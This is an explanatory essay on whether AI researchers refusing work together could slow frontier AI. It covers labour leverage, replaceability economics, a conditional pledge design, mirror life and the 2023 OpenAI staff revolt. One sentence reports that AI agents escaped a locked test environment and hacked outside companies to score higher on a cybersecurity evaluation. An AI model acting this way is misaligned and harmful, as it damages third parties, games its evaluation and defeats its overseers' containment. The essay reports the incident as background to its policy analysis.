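# Could a coordinated refusal by AI researchers slow frontier AI development?

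## What a collective refusal is and what it would have to achieve

In a collective refusal, many AI researchers agree to withdraw their work, whether by striking, taking leave, resigning or declining certain tasks. Some people who fear that companies will soon build AI systems nobody can control have proposed this as a way to slow those companies down. The idea comes from ordinary labour disputes, in which strikers usually want better terms and willingly return to work once they get them. Researchers taking part in this kind of refusal would want the work itself to slow down or stop for a while, so anyone who took over their work would defeat the purpose, even if the employer suffered.

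### Frontier labs and their research staff

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the strongest level that exists. A model is the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot. The usual Western examples are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Meta. This definition is relative, so a company can stop being a frontier lab if its models stop improving. California's 2025 statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses a fixed threshold instead. It defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, including later fine-tuning, and a "large frontier developer" as a developer of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. The relative definition is more useful for judging a refusal, because the effect of a refusal depends heavily on which companies are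 close behind the leaders.

Training a model has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text and other data, in a few very large and costly runs a year. In post-training, researchers teach it to follow instructions and reason through problems, and they can keep improving it more or less continuously. Other staff collect and clean data, write the tests the lab uses to judge its models, and build the software that runs the chips. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, a newsletter article on how such teams work, gives figures for one modest project, the post-training of an open model called Tülu 3 at the research institute Ai2. More than twenty people worked on it from mid-July to late November 2024. They used between 100 and 600 graphics chips at a time and evaluated about a thousand models, including intermediate versions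 and competitors' models. The writer ranked computing power (compute) as the biggest constraint on the work and people willing to grind away at data as the second, and a refusal would take away only the people.

Frontier labs are far bigger than that, but according to Interconnects their core modelling teams stay small as the companies grow, and most employees do something else. A company can readily enlarge the teams that gather data or write tests, but it seems unable to enlarge the group that makes the final decisions about a pretraining run. One can therefore learn little from the number of refusers without knowing which jobs they hold.

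Capability work is research and engineering that makes models more able, for example by improving their mathematics or letting them work unsupervised for longer. Safety work is meant to make them less dangerous, by finding out when a model deceives its users or by training it not to. The distinction is clear in principle but blurs in the labs, as job advertisements show. In one OpenAI post, a safety researcher would train frontier models to take fewer harmful actions, working closely with the capabilities, pretraining and post-training teams. Another OpenAI post, for safety in pretraining, covers choosing data and exploring model architectures, which developers would also do to make a model more capable. Where a company holds a model back until its safety staff are satisfied, their work is also a step towards release.

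### The forms a refusal can take

The forms differ in what they withhold and for how long.

| Form | What it withholds | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | All work, or all work on a named product | Until the employer gives way or the strikers do |
| Leave | All work, within the terms of the contract if the employer agrees | A fixed term |
| Mass resignation | All work for that employer, along with what the leavers know about its methods | For good, unless they return |
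| Declining capability tasks while staying | Only the work that makes models more able | As long as the employer tolerates it |
| Conditional pledge | Nothing until enough others have signed, then whatever the pledge specifies | The term named in the pledge |

Resignation is permanent, which makes it look like the strongest of these options, but it withdraws nothing from the frontier as a whole if the researcher moves to another frontier lab. Declining tasks is gentler and lets safety work continue, but it leads to an argument over every borderline project. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is harsher about this approach. It argues that the labs mainly accelerate capabilities, and that a newcomer who plans to do safety research there and turn down the rest has misunderstood their incentives. That warning is meant for people thinking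 of joining, and it has less force against an established team that refuses together, because a whole team is harder to reassign or let go than one new recruit. The conditional pledge, which some advocates of a pause have proposed, addresses a different problem, which is that a person who stops alone gives up a salary and changes very little.

The closest current case is at Google DeepMind in London, where staff are campaigning against military use of Google's AI, not to slow its development. Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that the campaign includes plans for "research strikes", in which employees would abstain from work on core products such as Gemini. The workers also want an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. A union election covering 1,200 employees is due soon, according to Steinhorn (2026) in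 *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, a newsletter article from a labour-advocacy agency. Employees told her the company's legal position is that staff may bargain over hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. If that position holds, a refusal over the pace of AI would presumably have no better standing than one over weapons.

### Three aims that debates run together

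Saying that a refusal "would work" can mean that it would slow one lab, slow the frontier (the best models anyone has), or move governments or the public to act. These outcomes should be considered separately because a refusal can achieve one and fail at another.

Suppose company A's best model is three months ahead of company B's, and both companies improve at the same rate. All of A's researchers then stop work for six months, and A finds no replacements, so it makes no progress. B reaches A's old level after three months and keeps improving. When A's researchers return, B has the best model in the world, and it is as good as the one A would have had three months earlier if they had kept working. The refusal has delayed A by six months but the frontier by only three. If B had started two weeks behind, the frontier would have been delayed by two weeks.

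In this simple case, the delay to the frontier is the length of the stoppage or B's lag (how many months its best model is behind the leader's), whichever is shorter. In practice, the delay would shrink if some of A's researchers took jobs at B and sped it up, and grow if B had been relying on A's published methods. A longer delay would require B's staff to join the refusal, and it would then depend on company C's lag.

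The labs themselves reason this way about pausing. In June 2026 Anthropic argued for a pause mechanism covering several labs in several countries. According to Fudan University's summary of Anthropic's report, one lab pausing alone would achieve much less, because it would fall behind without gaining the safety it wanted. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was pausing parts of its own work on a model called Astra because of cybersecurity concerns, as Axios reported in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The model came out in early September, and the pause did not oblige other labs to wait.

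A refusal could influence governments or the public without slowing research. A strike that the employer defeats in two weeks could still persuade a legislature that the people closest to the technology are frightened of it. It could also have no effect on frontier development for a year and then lead to a law that binds every lab. Similarly, evidence that a resignation made headlines does not show whether research slowed.

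### What makes the threat credible

The threat of a refusal can also have an effect before anyone stops work. The threat is credible when its targets believe that those making it will carry it out and that it will hurt. On the second point, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that employees' leverage had always come from making a disputed project so expensive that it was no longer worth it.

Whether managers believe that researchers will go through with a refusal depends on what the researchers would lose by it. Very high pay lets researchers build up enough savings to go months without a salary, but it also gives them more to lose. Some evidence suggests that executives take their scientists' displeasure seriously. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political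 group that some researchers had openly criticised, and that employees say they helped push the company towards working with state lawmakers on regulation. Curi adds that executives were also responding to a wider political backlash, so it is uncertain how much influence the employees had. Cancelling a donation is also a much smaller concession than slowing research. In early October OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi reads this as a sign that the company's tolerance of dissent has limits, but the three were not accused of refusing work, so the firings are weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat strikers.

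How much a refusal hurts a company is separate from how much it slows research. Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind researcher who resigned over military contracts, told Steinhorn that the labs "cannot afford strikes" because their systems need continuous maintenance. That may well be true, but maintenance keeps today's products running. A strike that interrupts it could cost a company a great deal of revenue within days and so win a concession, while delaying the next model by only those few days. A walkout by a small pretraining group, by contrast, might set the next model back by months without customers noticing.

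The effect of a refusal also depends on what the researchers demand. A company that agrees to slow down while its rivals do not will fall behind them, and management will weigh that against losing staff. In July 2026, more than 1,200 lab employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, which asked the US government to help build the means of slowing AI. They cited "intense competitive pressure" against any one lab slowing alone, as Axios noted in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A company can more easily grant a demand to slow down if the others do than a demand to slow down regardless, but the conditional demand achieves nothing until the others agree.

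### How the work could continue

An employer, or the industry around it, can avoid the harm from a refusal in three ways. Two are forms of absorption, in which another person, company or country takes up the refused work, and the third is automation.

A lab can hire replacements for researchers who refuse to work. Curi describes the best researchers as extremely scarce, with pay packages for the most elite reaching hundreds of millions of dollars after the bidding of 2025, which suggests that replacements would be slow and expensive to find. If lab A hires them from lab B, another frontier lab, B loses researchers, so the frontier as a whole recovers less than A does. Recruits from universities or smaller firms add to the frontier workforce once they have learned the job.

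A lab can also hand the work to its own AI systems. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude now writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges into its codebase, and that Anthropic's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). These reports make it harder to assume that work at a lab would stop if its researchers refused to do it. They don't show how well the lab would do without its senior people, since writing code is one part of research and an intern ordinarily works under a supervisor.

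Rivals can also carry on with the work. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, rejected any American pause on the grounds that "the Chinese won't pause". Other American companies could also step in, as they recently did in a different line of work, military contracting. Nolan reported that when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for using its models, OpenAI, xAI, Google and others signed similar contracts, so the Pentagon still had suppliers.

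New hires and automation can help a company whose staff have walked out, but rivals make its position worse because it loses ground to them every week. Strong competition therefore gives researchers more power over their own employer but less over the frontier.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June the company said that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios described these events as the background to the July petition. They persuaded many people inside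 the labs that a slowdown might become necessary, and by September at least one Anthropic researcher had resigned rather than keep contributing to the race. Meanwhile, progress in automation limited how long researchers could keep whatever leverage they had. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that the time to organise is now, before companies can claim that researchers too are replaceable.

There are roughly four views on what a refusal would achieve. Some people think it could slow frontier development, because few people can build frontier models and the labs cannot do without them. Sceptics think new recruits, AI systems or companies whose staff had not joined the refusal would continue the work. Others worry that the researchers most willing to join are at the most cautious labs, so a refusal would hold those labs back and leave less careful ones in the lead. A fourth group thinks the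 delay hardly matters, because the main value of a refusal is that it would show governments and the public how seriously the people building these systems take the danger.

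## The case that researchers could slow AI by refusing together

People who think a refusal could slow AI argue that few researchers can build frontier models. The labs compete hard for these researchers, which gives them leverage over their employers that most staff lack. Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) developed this argument when the industry was much smaller. It opens with a 2019 remark by Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who advised researchers to "vote with their feet" and avoid companies whose aims they disliked, because there "aren't enough researchers to go around".

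Hassabis was talking about choosing between employers, not stopping work. Belfield was also interested in how companies behave, and his best example is Google's work on Project Maven, a US military AI programme. About 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April 2018, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. Google could meet the employees' demand by dropping one project, but a lab whose staff object to capability work in general would have to give up its main activity.

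### Five sources of bargaining power

Belfield borrowed his test from labour economics. Workers have bargaining power when they can inflict losses on an employer who won't agree, and can bear or avoid their own losses. He looked at five factors that affect bargaining power.

One is the employer's product, because online services need constant upkeep and a company cannot stockpile them to sell during a strike. Belfield added that companies selling to the general public have more to fear from bad publicity than those with a few large clients. This still applies to ChatGPT and Gemini in 2026, though mainly as leverage over revenue.

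Employers had a bargaining advantage over technology workers in 2020. Few workers belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements restricted what they could say in public, even after leaving. But many had enough savings to go without a salary for a while and could find similar jobs elsewhere. Little has changed, as Google DeepMind's response to its staff's union campaign shows.

Whether a refusal works depends most on how the company produces things. Belfield found that AI employers depended on highly skilled people, that "replacements are hard to obtain", and that a lab could not keep going with a skeleton crew. He thought this dependence might weaken if labs moved from research towards routine implementation, but automation has weakened it instead. Top researchers still seem hard to replace, judging by their pay, but a skeleton crew with AI agents can do far more than one could in 2020,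 so the finding about skeleton crews needs fresh evidence.

Belfield was already unsure whether researchers would stay scarce. High salaries showed that labs wanted more researchers than they could find, but he warned that supply would grow. Governments were paying for more doctorates, university enrolments were rising and online courses were teaching people outside universities. A doctorate in machine learning took about four years in Britain and six in the United States, so many students who began around 2020 have now finished. He also saw that demand might grow just as fast. The bidding for elite researchers in 2025 suggests that demand for them did, but it is weak evidence about demand for the larger number of researchers below them.

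The last factor is commitment to acting together. Belfield cited a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers generally. He wondered whether newcomers would share the outlook of people who had spent years at the same few conferences. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, thought that resistance had lessened, citing signs that AI companies were taking on more military work with fewer objections from staff. The "Pacing the Frontier" petition of July 2026 is evidence of a revival. According to Axios, one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". But signing a petition is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a salary, so the petition is good evidence that many researchers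 are worried but rather weak evidence that they would stop work.

### One resignation and a thousand

A venture capitalist who invests in AI makes a bolder claim about researchers' power in Brookings' *Researchers United?*, written in early 2025. The investor describes the loss of staff as "potentially fatal" for a lab and calls these employees perhaps "the most powerful workforce in modern history". But the investor concedes that there may be no single employee who could stop a release, and that when people resign in frustration, others take their place, often with similar ideas. The article proposes staff representatives on boards and formal councils to advise executives. The investor also suggests that sharing power with staff can help a company build faster, so someone can believe that researchers have leverage without wanting them to use it to slow AI.

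Researchers could be powerful as a group even though each one is easy to replace. A lab that loses one researcher only has to hire the next best candidate, who may be nearly as good, but a lab that loses hundreds has to hire from much further down its list of candidates.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the frontier labs together employ 2,000 people on one kind of research, and that 300 people elsewhere could do it after a few months' training. If one researcher resigns, the lab hires the best of the 300 and soon makes up the loss. If 1,000 resign in the same week, the labs can fill at most 300 of the posts, and at least 700 stay empty until more people learn the work. Training them will be slow, because many of the people who would normally teach them have left.

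If a thousand AI researchers quit together and only 300 capable people outside the labs were available to replace them, the labs would be short of researchers, even if any one of the thousand could have resigned without making a difference. They would have to leave at about the same time. If they left over five years, at 200 a year, universities and smaller companies could probably supply replacements as they went. The argument also depends on the number of available replacements. With 3,000 capable people outside the labs instead of 300, a thousand researchers would be nearly as replaceable as one. AI systems that could do the work would have the same effect as more human replacements.

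### A pledge that binds only if others sign

A thousand people will not stop work in the same week without some way of arranging it. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted online in May 2026, offers one. Its author suspects that many researchers keep doing work that worries them because they feel powerless to change its course alone. The remedy is a conditional pledge, which would work as follows:

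1. Organisers survey employees of the frontier labs, asking whether they would sign any version of the pledge and, if not, what prevents them.
2. If some version attracts enough support, the organisers open a secure website. Each person who signs gives a real name, proves that they work at one of the labs, and promises to walk away from capability work for at least K months if at least N employees of every lab on the list sign.
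3. The website shows the public how many people have signed at each lab, under labels such as "Org. A", and keeps their names secret.
4. Once every lab has N signatures, the organisers publish the names and the halt begins.

The author's first list has seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI and two Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Participants could take holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and do only safety projects. The author leaves N and K open because the survey is meant to find out what people would accept.

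The author requires every lab to reach N signatures to address the fear that one company's staff will stop while its rivals carry on. This requirement also gives the least willing lab a veto. If N were 100, 1,200 signatures at the five Western companies would trigger nothing if DeepSeek had only 99. The author asks readers whether a version without the Chinese labs would be worthwhile. Dropping them would make the trigger much easier to reach, but Western researchers might then refuse to sign for fear that the Chinese labs would carry on.

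Choosing N is also awkward because a low number might trigger a halt too small for the labs to notice, while a high one might never be reached. A flat number also doesn't account for the size of each lab or which jobs the signatories do.

The pledge also does not remove the temptation to back out. The public tallies would warn signatories that the trigger was close, giving them time to prepare but also time to withdraw, since the author expects to let people revoke a pledge if their circumstances change. After the trigger, a signatory could reason that one more person at work would hardly weaken the halt. The plan's only penalty for staying at work is embarrassment, because signatories' names would be published.

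The author acknowledges several reasons people might not sign. Those who walk out against their managers' wishes could lose their jobs, and some could not afford to go without pay for the whole period. Foreign staff in the United States on H-1B work visas who lost their jobs would have 60 days to find another employer to sponsor them. This could affect many people, since about two thirds of the top AI researchers in the country were educated abroad, mostly in China and India, although some now have permanent residence or citizenship. Staff at Chinese labs might attract government scrutiny and face consequences beyond dismissal, in a country with fewer precedents for this kind of collective action.

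The organisers must also confirm that each signatory works at a lab without the lab finding out. This problem is unsolved, and the author doubts that anyone can verify a work email address with no risk. If the names leaked before the trigger, signatories could be punished for a halt that had not begun. The author could not run the project and offered it to anyone who would. The proposal is best read as a design for a refusal, since it contains no evidence yet that researchers would join one.

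### The mirror life comparison

The author's example to follow is mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known living things use. Nobody has made one. Many biologists fear that mirror bacteria could evade the immune systems of people, animals and crops, and spread without natural enemies. ZME Science reported that in December 2024 nearly 40 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for research on mirror microbes to stop. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that some of them had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, and that they believed nobody was still pursuing mirror bacteria.

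This is a case of experts giving up a line of research they had helped to start. The pledge's author calls it a moratorium, which overstates how formal it is. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady still recommends a global moratorium as a sensible first step. So far there is a widely shared decision not to do the work, with some backing from funders. ECOticias reported that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have said they will not fund attempts to create mirror organisms.

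It was also unusually easy to give up. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, puts the technology perhaps 10 to 30 years away, so no company had to withdraw a product. Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that studies mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, whereas mirror bacteria are "not very useful, but very dangerous". Biologists can therefore refuse to work on the bacteria and still make a career of studying the molecules.

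AI researchers cannot separate dangerous work from useful work so easily. The same model can write useful software and find security holes for a criminal, and the improvements that worry people are often the ones that customers pay for. Funders helped restrain work on mirror life by refusing to pay for it, but the AI labs' funders have enormous sums that depend on the work continuing. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in May 2026, with a stock market listing expected later in the year (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). The pledge asks for less in one way, since it would last only some months, but it would still interrupt the labs' central business.

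Biologists have had trouble agreeing on where to stop, even with so little money at stake. Some would allow researchers to build a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the part of a cell that assembles proteins, because it could help manufacture useful molecules. Others think it comes too close to a living mirror cell. The biochemist David Perrin doubts that mirror bacteria would be especially dangerous. AI researchers could expect similar arguments over what counts as capability work, with managers pressing for the definition that rules out the least.

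The comparison holds up better for what happens after the experts act. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed voluntary commitments by scientists and funders that could lead to stronger action by governments. A halt by AI researchers could do the same, but it would have to last long enough for governments to respond, while employers with a great deal to lose tried to end it.

### The OpenAI staff revolt of November 2023

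The AI industry has one example of almost everyone at a frontier lab threatening to leave together. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the next day, Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company to take in Altman and anyone who followed him. On Monday 20 November, staff wrote to the board threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors reinstated Altman and resigned. By the end of that day, 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed the letter, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam Altman's ousting* (2023). Altman returned five days after his dismissal.

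The directors had good reason to believe the threat. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured the staff that it had jobs for all of them (Gulf News, *Reports said as many as 500 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed the letter*). Microsoft was also ready to take over the OpenAI shares of those who joined it, which one of OpenAI's co-founders estimated would cost about $25 billion (Gulf News, *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment*). The signatories would therefore have lost very little by leaving. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to remove Altman, testified in 2026 that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" (Luciano-Adams).

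The staff were also asking for something the board could grant quickly and that would let their work continue as before. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had helped to remove Altman and then signed the letter. He later testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). A researcher who wants to slow AI, by contrast, has to be willing to do the company some damage.

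The episode shows that the staff of a frontier lab can organise almost unanimously within days, and that the people in charge take the prospect of losing them very seriously. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he feared a mass departure would be very bad for both companies. The episode also supports Belfield's point about replacements, because a board that could easily have hired another 747 people would have had little reason to give way. But senior executives signed the letter too, and the largest investor was offering to employ everyone. Researchers who stopped work to slow AI could expect most executives and investors to oppose them.

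The Microsoft jobs that made the OpenAI staff's threat credible would also have kept the research going, which is a deeper weakness of the revolt as a precedent for stopping. Staff who left would have resumed much the same work at Microsoft after losing some weeks or months in the move. Researchers refusing in order to slow the frontier could not take jobs like those. They would need savings, outside financial support or work unrelated to capabilities. Their threat would be more serious for a lab than the one OpenAI's board faced, because the work itself would stop, but managers would have less reason to believe the researchers would carry it out.

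## The case that the work would go on without them

Sceptics can accept that frontier researchers are highly paid and work in small teams, and still doubt that a refusal would slow AI. A lab whose researchers walked out would keep its chips, its money and its plans, and it would have every reason to get the work done some other way. The simplest version of their argument is about one person:

1. If a researcher refuses the work, the lab will fill the post.
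2. The replacement will do nearly the same work, nearly as well.
3. Refusing therefore changes almost nothing about what the lab builds, or when.

Philosophers and career advisers call this the replaceability argument. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given person did not. The argument appeals to people inside the labs partly because a researcher can find it persuasive while believing that the work is dangerous.

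### From chemical weapons to career advice

In a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument that someone else would do the work anyway. In his main example, a scientist agrees that his country would do better not to develop chemical and biological weapons, but takes a job developing them because someone else would otherwise take it. People defended British arms sales to South Africa in the same way. Glover objected that this reasoning excuses far too much, including working as a hired killer, since somebody will always take that job. But he thought it very hard to refute for anyone who, like him, judges acts by their consequences. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's teaching notes on the paper, he accepted that an act which truly makes no difference isn't wrong. Politicians still use the argument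 to defend arms sales to oppressive regimes. *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2020) replies that such sales often do leave the victims worse off.

Glover distinguished "someone else will do it" from the claim that one person's part is too small to matter. To answer the second claim, he imagined 100 armed bandits raiding a village where 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice one missing bean, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch. Glover concluded that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm. By the same reasoning, if 1,000 researchers together delayed the frontier by 90 days, each would account for about two hours of the delay. Elga also rejects the idea that many imperceptible contributions to a harm are all blameless, in *Against the no-difference argument* (2023).

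This doesn't help if the lab replaces everyone who refuses, because then there is no delay to divide. For that case, Glover looked at the side effects of refusing: the scientist can do something more useful, may influence colleagues, and can campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. He admitted that these effects could be slight for an obscure scientist with a family to support and little chance of other work. He also described "spirals", in which the number of people doing something affects how many do it next, as when people abandon a currency because others have. A refusal could grow or fall apart in the same way.

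80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good, later popularised the argument. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) illustrates it with Sophie, who could save ten lives a week as a charity worker. If she turned the job down, a slightly less efficient replacement might save nine, so she adds only one. MacAskill applied the same reasoning to harmful jobs. If Sophie refused a job as a petrochemical engineer, somebody else would take it and carbon emissions would probably be no lower. He concluded that people could often do more good by taking lucrative, even controversial, jobs and giving much of the pay away. But Sophie's contribution as a charity worker depends on how effective her replacement would be. If the replacement saved only five lives a week, she would add five.

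The effect of a refusal also depends on where the replacement comes from. Todd (2012), in a thesis on ethical careers, pointed out that each person who fills a post may leave another one empty, so one refusal can set off a chain of replacements. If the chain ends with an unfilled research post at another frontier lab, the labs as a group are still one researcher short, but they make up the loss if it reaches someone working outside frontier AI, such as at a bank.

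80,000 Hours later became much more cautious. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), it said that skilled posts often go unfilled and that people usually can't tell how much of someone's work would have happened anyway. It apologised for sometimes presenting "a misleadingly simple view", which it had used as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. Its review of jobs at the labs, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, updated 2024), says the argument isn't "that strong", because the person who gets an offer is probably better than the next candidate, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that the labs are short of talent. The review adds that there is a moral case for not doing harmful work yourself, even if someone else will do it. That may be a good reason to resign, but it is irrelevant to whether AI slows down.

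These corrections are enough to reject the claim that a refusal would change nothing, but not to estimate how much it would change. High salaries show that labs want more researchers, but we would also need to know how many more would join if the labs paid even more.

### Why employers usually fill only part of the gap

When workers withdraw, employers have to offer more pay to replace them. The higher pay draws some people away from other work, but it also leads employers to settle for fewer staff than before, so newcomers replace only some of the workers who left.

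The size of each part depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do the job rises when pay rises by 1%. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the number of people employers want falls when pay rises by 1%. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, gives a formula for splitting the gains when someone joins a market, and the same fraction gives the share of withdrawn labour that employers fail to replace:

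share lost = elasticity of demand ÷ (elasticity of supply + elasticity of demand)

Suppose that 2,000 people do frontier research and 100 of them, or 5%, refuse to continue. Pay then rises by 5% divided by the sum of the elasticities of supply and demand for researchers. If the two elasticities are equal, half the gap left by those who refuse stays open. All the figures in this table are invented.

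| Case | Elasticity of supply | Elasticity of demand | Rise in pay | Newcomers | Net loss of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits are easy to find | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5% | 75 | 25 |
| Recruits are hard to find | 0.125 | 0.5 | 8% | 20 | 80 |
| Recruits are hard to find, but labs will pay almost anything | 0.125 | 0.05 | 29% | 71 | 29 |

The last row should worry people who favour a refusal. Scarcity alone doesn't protect a refusal, because a rich employer whose demand hardly responds to price can keep raising pay until people accept. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* suggests that demand is fairly inelastic wherever human knowledge is the main input, since firms cannot easily substitute anything else. AI may be changing that. Some of the people who refused may also accept the higher pay.

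Kuhn thinks some employers behave differently. His example is Jane Street, a trading firm that he says hires everyone good enough that it can find. Such a firm has no queue of rejected but qualified applicants, so when one person leaves, it has one person fewer. In the formula, demand is then infinitely elastic and none of the gap is filled. A commenter on Kuhn's article replied that the firm's standard would probably fall as people left the industry, letting in candidates it would once have turned away. If frontier labs hire like this, the dispute becomes how far they could lower their standards before research suffered.

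Todd, commenting on the same article, estimated that one extra worker usually adds between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job. In its economic analysis, 80,000 Hours considered about 0.6 a reasonable estimate for qualified doctors in Britain, and expected a figure close to 1 in highly specialised jobs, where the ordinary market model does not apply. These are rough judgements about other occupations, but they suggest that full replacement is unusual.

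The model also treats all workers as equally good, so it doesn't test the second premise of the replaceability argument. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) tested it by drawing imaginary applicants at random. When ability followed a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the second-best applicant was nearly as good as the best. When it followed a log-normal distribution, in which a few people are far better than everyone else, the gap between the top two grew as more people applied. Even then, the gap between the tenth and eleventh was only a twentieth as large as the gap between the top two. 80,000 Hours suspected that difficult creative work such as research has wide gaps at the top, but was very unsure.

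So the sceptic is probably right about a typical researcher at a lab that employs hundreds, but may be badly wrong about the few who lead a pretraining run. The result for the tenth and eleventh applicants also gives the sceptic's view less support when hundreds leave at once and the lab has to hire from far down its list.

### What sceptics must show when many refuse

The supply-and-demand model works best for small changes. In the last row of the table, where 1,000 of the 2,000 researchers refuse, pay nearly quadruples and more than 700 newcomers arrive. But labs can't hire 700 trained people by next month, at any salary, if those people don't exist. To argue that a mass refusal would fail, sceptics therefore have to show separately that labs can hire enough people, that machines can do the work hiring doesn't cover, and that rivals will do whatever is left.

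The claim that labs could hire replacements is partly about speed, since a refusal might last only six months. It would be wrong if posts stayed empty for most of that time despite very large offers, or if recruits took a year to become as productive as the people they replaced. Evidence that labs easily replace ordinary departures would not answer either objection, because those departures come a few at a time.

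Whether AI could replace researchers who refuse to work depends on how much research a lab could do with its AI systems, its compute and very few experienced people. The amount of code that AI writes doesn't show this. The best test would be to remove most of the experienced researchers from a real project for some months and measure how much the models still improved. If progress fell almost as much as it would have without AI, the claim that AI could replace them would fail.

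The claim about rivals matters most to whether a refusal would slow the frontier as a whole, rather than one company. It requires that a lab whose staff have not joined the refusal be close behind the leader and able to keep improving by itself. The claim is weaker if that lab is far behind, depends on the leader's published methods, or is moving so fast mainly because the leader is and would slow down if the leader stopped.

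The sceptics' case can hold even if each claim is only partly true. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that hiring replaces 40% of the refused work and machines do half of what remains. The lab is then missing 30% of that work, and even this loss could be irrelevant to the frontier if a rival is two weeks behind. Someone who defends a refusal therefore has to show that a sizeable gap remains after accounting for hiring, automation and rivals, not only that researchers are scarce.

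The three claims can also undercut one another. If a lab replaces its staff by hiring from a rival, the rival becomes weaker. If the refusal spreads to all the leading labs, most people with the right experience will be refusing, and hiring becomes much harder everywhere. Automation is a harder problem for a refusal, because AI systems that could replace researchers at one lab could probably replace them at its competitors too. A sceptic's argument is therefore harder to undercut if it relies mainly on automation rather than recruitment.

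### Whether the labs could make up the lost time

Even if all three claims fail and research stops for six months, sceptics can still say that the refusal has only postponed the work. Chips would keep arriving and investors might keep paying, so the researchers would return to more compute and money than they left.

Growth in compute could shorten the delay, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a lab completes 10 units of research a month for the first six months, 12 a month for the next six and 14 a month after that, with the whole increase coming from extra compute. Without a stoppage, it completes 60 units by the end of month 6 and 132 by the end of month 12. If its researchers stop for the first six months and then resume at the faster rate of 12, the lab reaches 60 units at the end of month 11, five months late. It reaches 132 units a little over four months late. After work resumes,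 the lab stays 60 units behind its original schedule, but the delay shrinks because extra compute lets it complete 60 units in less time.

A more troubling version of the argument is that a stoppage would make AI more dangerous. 80,000 Hours' review of jobs at the labs describes a "hardware overhang", in which compute builds up while research is held back, so progress is faster when it resumes. Society would then have less time to adapt, and safety researchers would have less time to study models that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous.

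Both versions assume that compute keeps growing whether or not research continues. That is plausible for a stoppage of a few months, because the labs have already ordered their chips, but less plausible for a long one, because investors who see no new models may stop paying for data centres. The catch-up also depends on extra compute making research faster. If researchers spend most of their time working out what to try next, more chips will recover little of the lost time.

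Even a postponement may be useful. In the example, governments and safety researchers get five extra months before the first milestone and four before the second, which they could use to pass a law or find a flaw in a safety method. The 2023 version of 80,000 Hours' review considered the overhang, but its best guess was still that having less time to reduce the risks was probably the more important effect. That review was about whether people should help speed AI up, not about a sudden stop. The delay would also be more valuable if the researchers who refused capability work carried on with safety work than if they stopped working altogether.

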